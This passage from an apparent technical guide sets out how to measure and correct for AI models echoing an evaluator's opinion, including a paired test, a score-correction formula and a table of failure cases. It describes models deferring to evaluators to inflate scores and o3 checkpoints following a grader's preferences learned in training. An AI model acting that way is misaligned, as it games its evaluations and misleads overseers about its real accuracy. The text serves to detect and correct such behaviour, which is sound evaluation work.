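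A developer can check for these leaks by randomly assigning opposite opinions to a set of prompts, applying the blinding, and having a separate model predict which opinion each prompt originally contained. If the two opinions are equally common and the model is right clearly more than half the time, information about the opinion is leaking. Without random assignment, the model could succeed just by picking the more popular opinion.

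No such check can find a preference that the model learned from its grader in training. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested followed a grader's preferences even when the prompt did not mention them, so there was nothing to delete. To remove the preference, the developer would have to change the reward or train the model further. Raters have a similar problem when they can guess an AI's verdict without being shown it.

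### A paired test for echoing

Since blinding can fail unnoticed, a developer may prefer to leave the evaluator's opinion in and measure its effect. To do this, the developer shows the model every item twice, in separate sessions, with opposite opinions from the evaluator. For example, the evaluator is fairly sure that antibiotics would help in one version and that they wouldn't in the other.

Let r₁ be the rate at which the model gives answer A when the evaluator favours A, and r₂ the rate at which it gives the same answer when the evaluator favours B. If the model echoes on a share s of the items and otherwise gives answer A at a rate p, then

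r₁ = s + (1 − s)p,

r₂ = (1 − s)p,

and therefore s = r₁ − r₂.

A model that recommends antibiotics 70% of the time to the first rater and 20% of the time to the second has an s of 0.5. Comparing a prompt that contains an opinion with one that doesn't can also give an estimate of s, but those prompts also differ in length and tone. In the paired test both versions contain an opinion, so such differences mostly cancel out. Shapira and colleagues took a similar precaution when they set a user against an outside source, running each prompt again with the two endorsements swapped so that neither party gained from backing the more plausible answer.

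The test works on people too. Yan paired each scenario with good advice for some participants and misleading advice for others. Trainees who saw the AI's advice before judging chose the expert panel's answer 66.2% of the time when the AI recommended it and 37.3% when the AI recommended something else, so they adopted the AI's answer on roughly 29% of the items. Trainees who judged first adopted it on about 12%.

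Once s is known, the developer can remove the echoed agreement from a score. In the earlier model of score inflation, the measured score is s plus (1 − s) times the agreement the model would have earned with its own answers. Rearranging gives

corrected agreement = (measured score − s) / (1 − s).

For the model that scored 0.81 while echoing half the time, this gives (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.62, the score it would have received without echoing.

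Agreement is still not accuracy, because the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the developer has a set of items with trusted answers and finds that the evaluator is right on 70% of them, so q = 0.7. With two possible answers and independent errors, the accuracy of the model's own answers is

a = (corrected agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1) = (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.8.

This is how often the model would be right if it never echoed the evaluator. Its actual answers were right 75% of the time, because half of them were the evaluator's.

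### When the correction breaks

The calculation assumes that the model echoes the evaluator as often in the test as it did when it earned its score, that it echoes equally often on easy and hard items, and that its own errors are independent of the evaluator's. The next table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In every row, the true value of the model's own accuracy is 0.80, the evaluator is right 70% of the time, and the paired test gives an s of 0.5.

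| Situation | Measured score | Corrected agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Model and evaluator share a few errors | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| They share many errors | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| The model echoes only on the harder half of the items | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The model echoed on only a fifth of the items when it earned its score | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

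An accuracy of 1.15 is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. The figure of 0.95 is more dangerous because it looks plausible. It arises when the model and the evaluator are both wrong on 9% of the items, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Studies of AI judges suggest that a model and an AI evaluator will often share more errors than that.

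In the fourth row, the model is always right on the easy half and right 60% of the time on the hard half, where it always echoes. The correction recovers its accuracy only on the easy half. This pattern is likely in practice because models yield more readily on questions they find hard. A developer can reduce the problem by sorting items by difficulty and estimating s separately for each group, but can't learn from this how well the model would have done on items where it always echoes.

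The result in the last row could arise if the test states the evaluator's view outright but the model had to infer it in the real evaluation. The test should therefore convey the view the same way the real evaluation did.

Small samples also make the result imprecise. With 200 items, the estimate of s could be off by up to about 8 points in either direction, which alone would put the model's accuracy in the example anywhere from 62% to 93%. With 2,000 items, the range would be about 75% to 85%. The uncertainty grows as the evaluator gets worse, because the last step divides by 2q − 1. This divisor reaches zero when the evaluator is right half the time, and the evaluator's judgments then provide no information about the model's accuracy.

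A developer with plenty of trusted answers should grade the model against them directly. The correction is worth making when trusted answers are scarce and one estimate of the evaluator's reliability can be reused for many models or many unchecked items. Even then, the evaluator must be about as reliable on the unchecked items as on the trusted ones, which is doubtful if the trusted items are the easy ones.

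The estimate of s includes answers where the model sensibly gave weight to a well-informed person's view. The correction still works, because it only has to remove agreement that came from seeing the view. A model can also move away from the evaluator's view, which makes s negative. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out that the usual sycophancy scales cannot record this, because they treat zero as the best possible score. Deference on some topics can cancel out resistance on others, so an overall s near zero is a reason to check each topic separately.

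The paired test cannot detect a preference learned in training. A model that has learned to recommend antibiotics because its grader liked them will recommend them to both raters, so s will be zero. Detecting that kind of agreement takes a method like that of Højmark and colleagues, which changes what the model believes about its grader.
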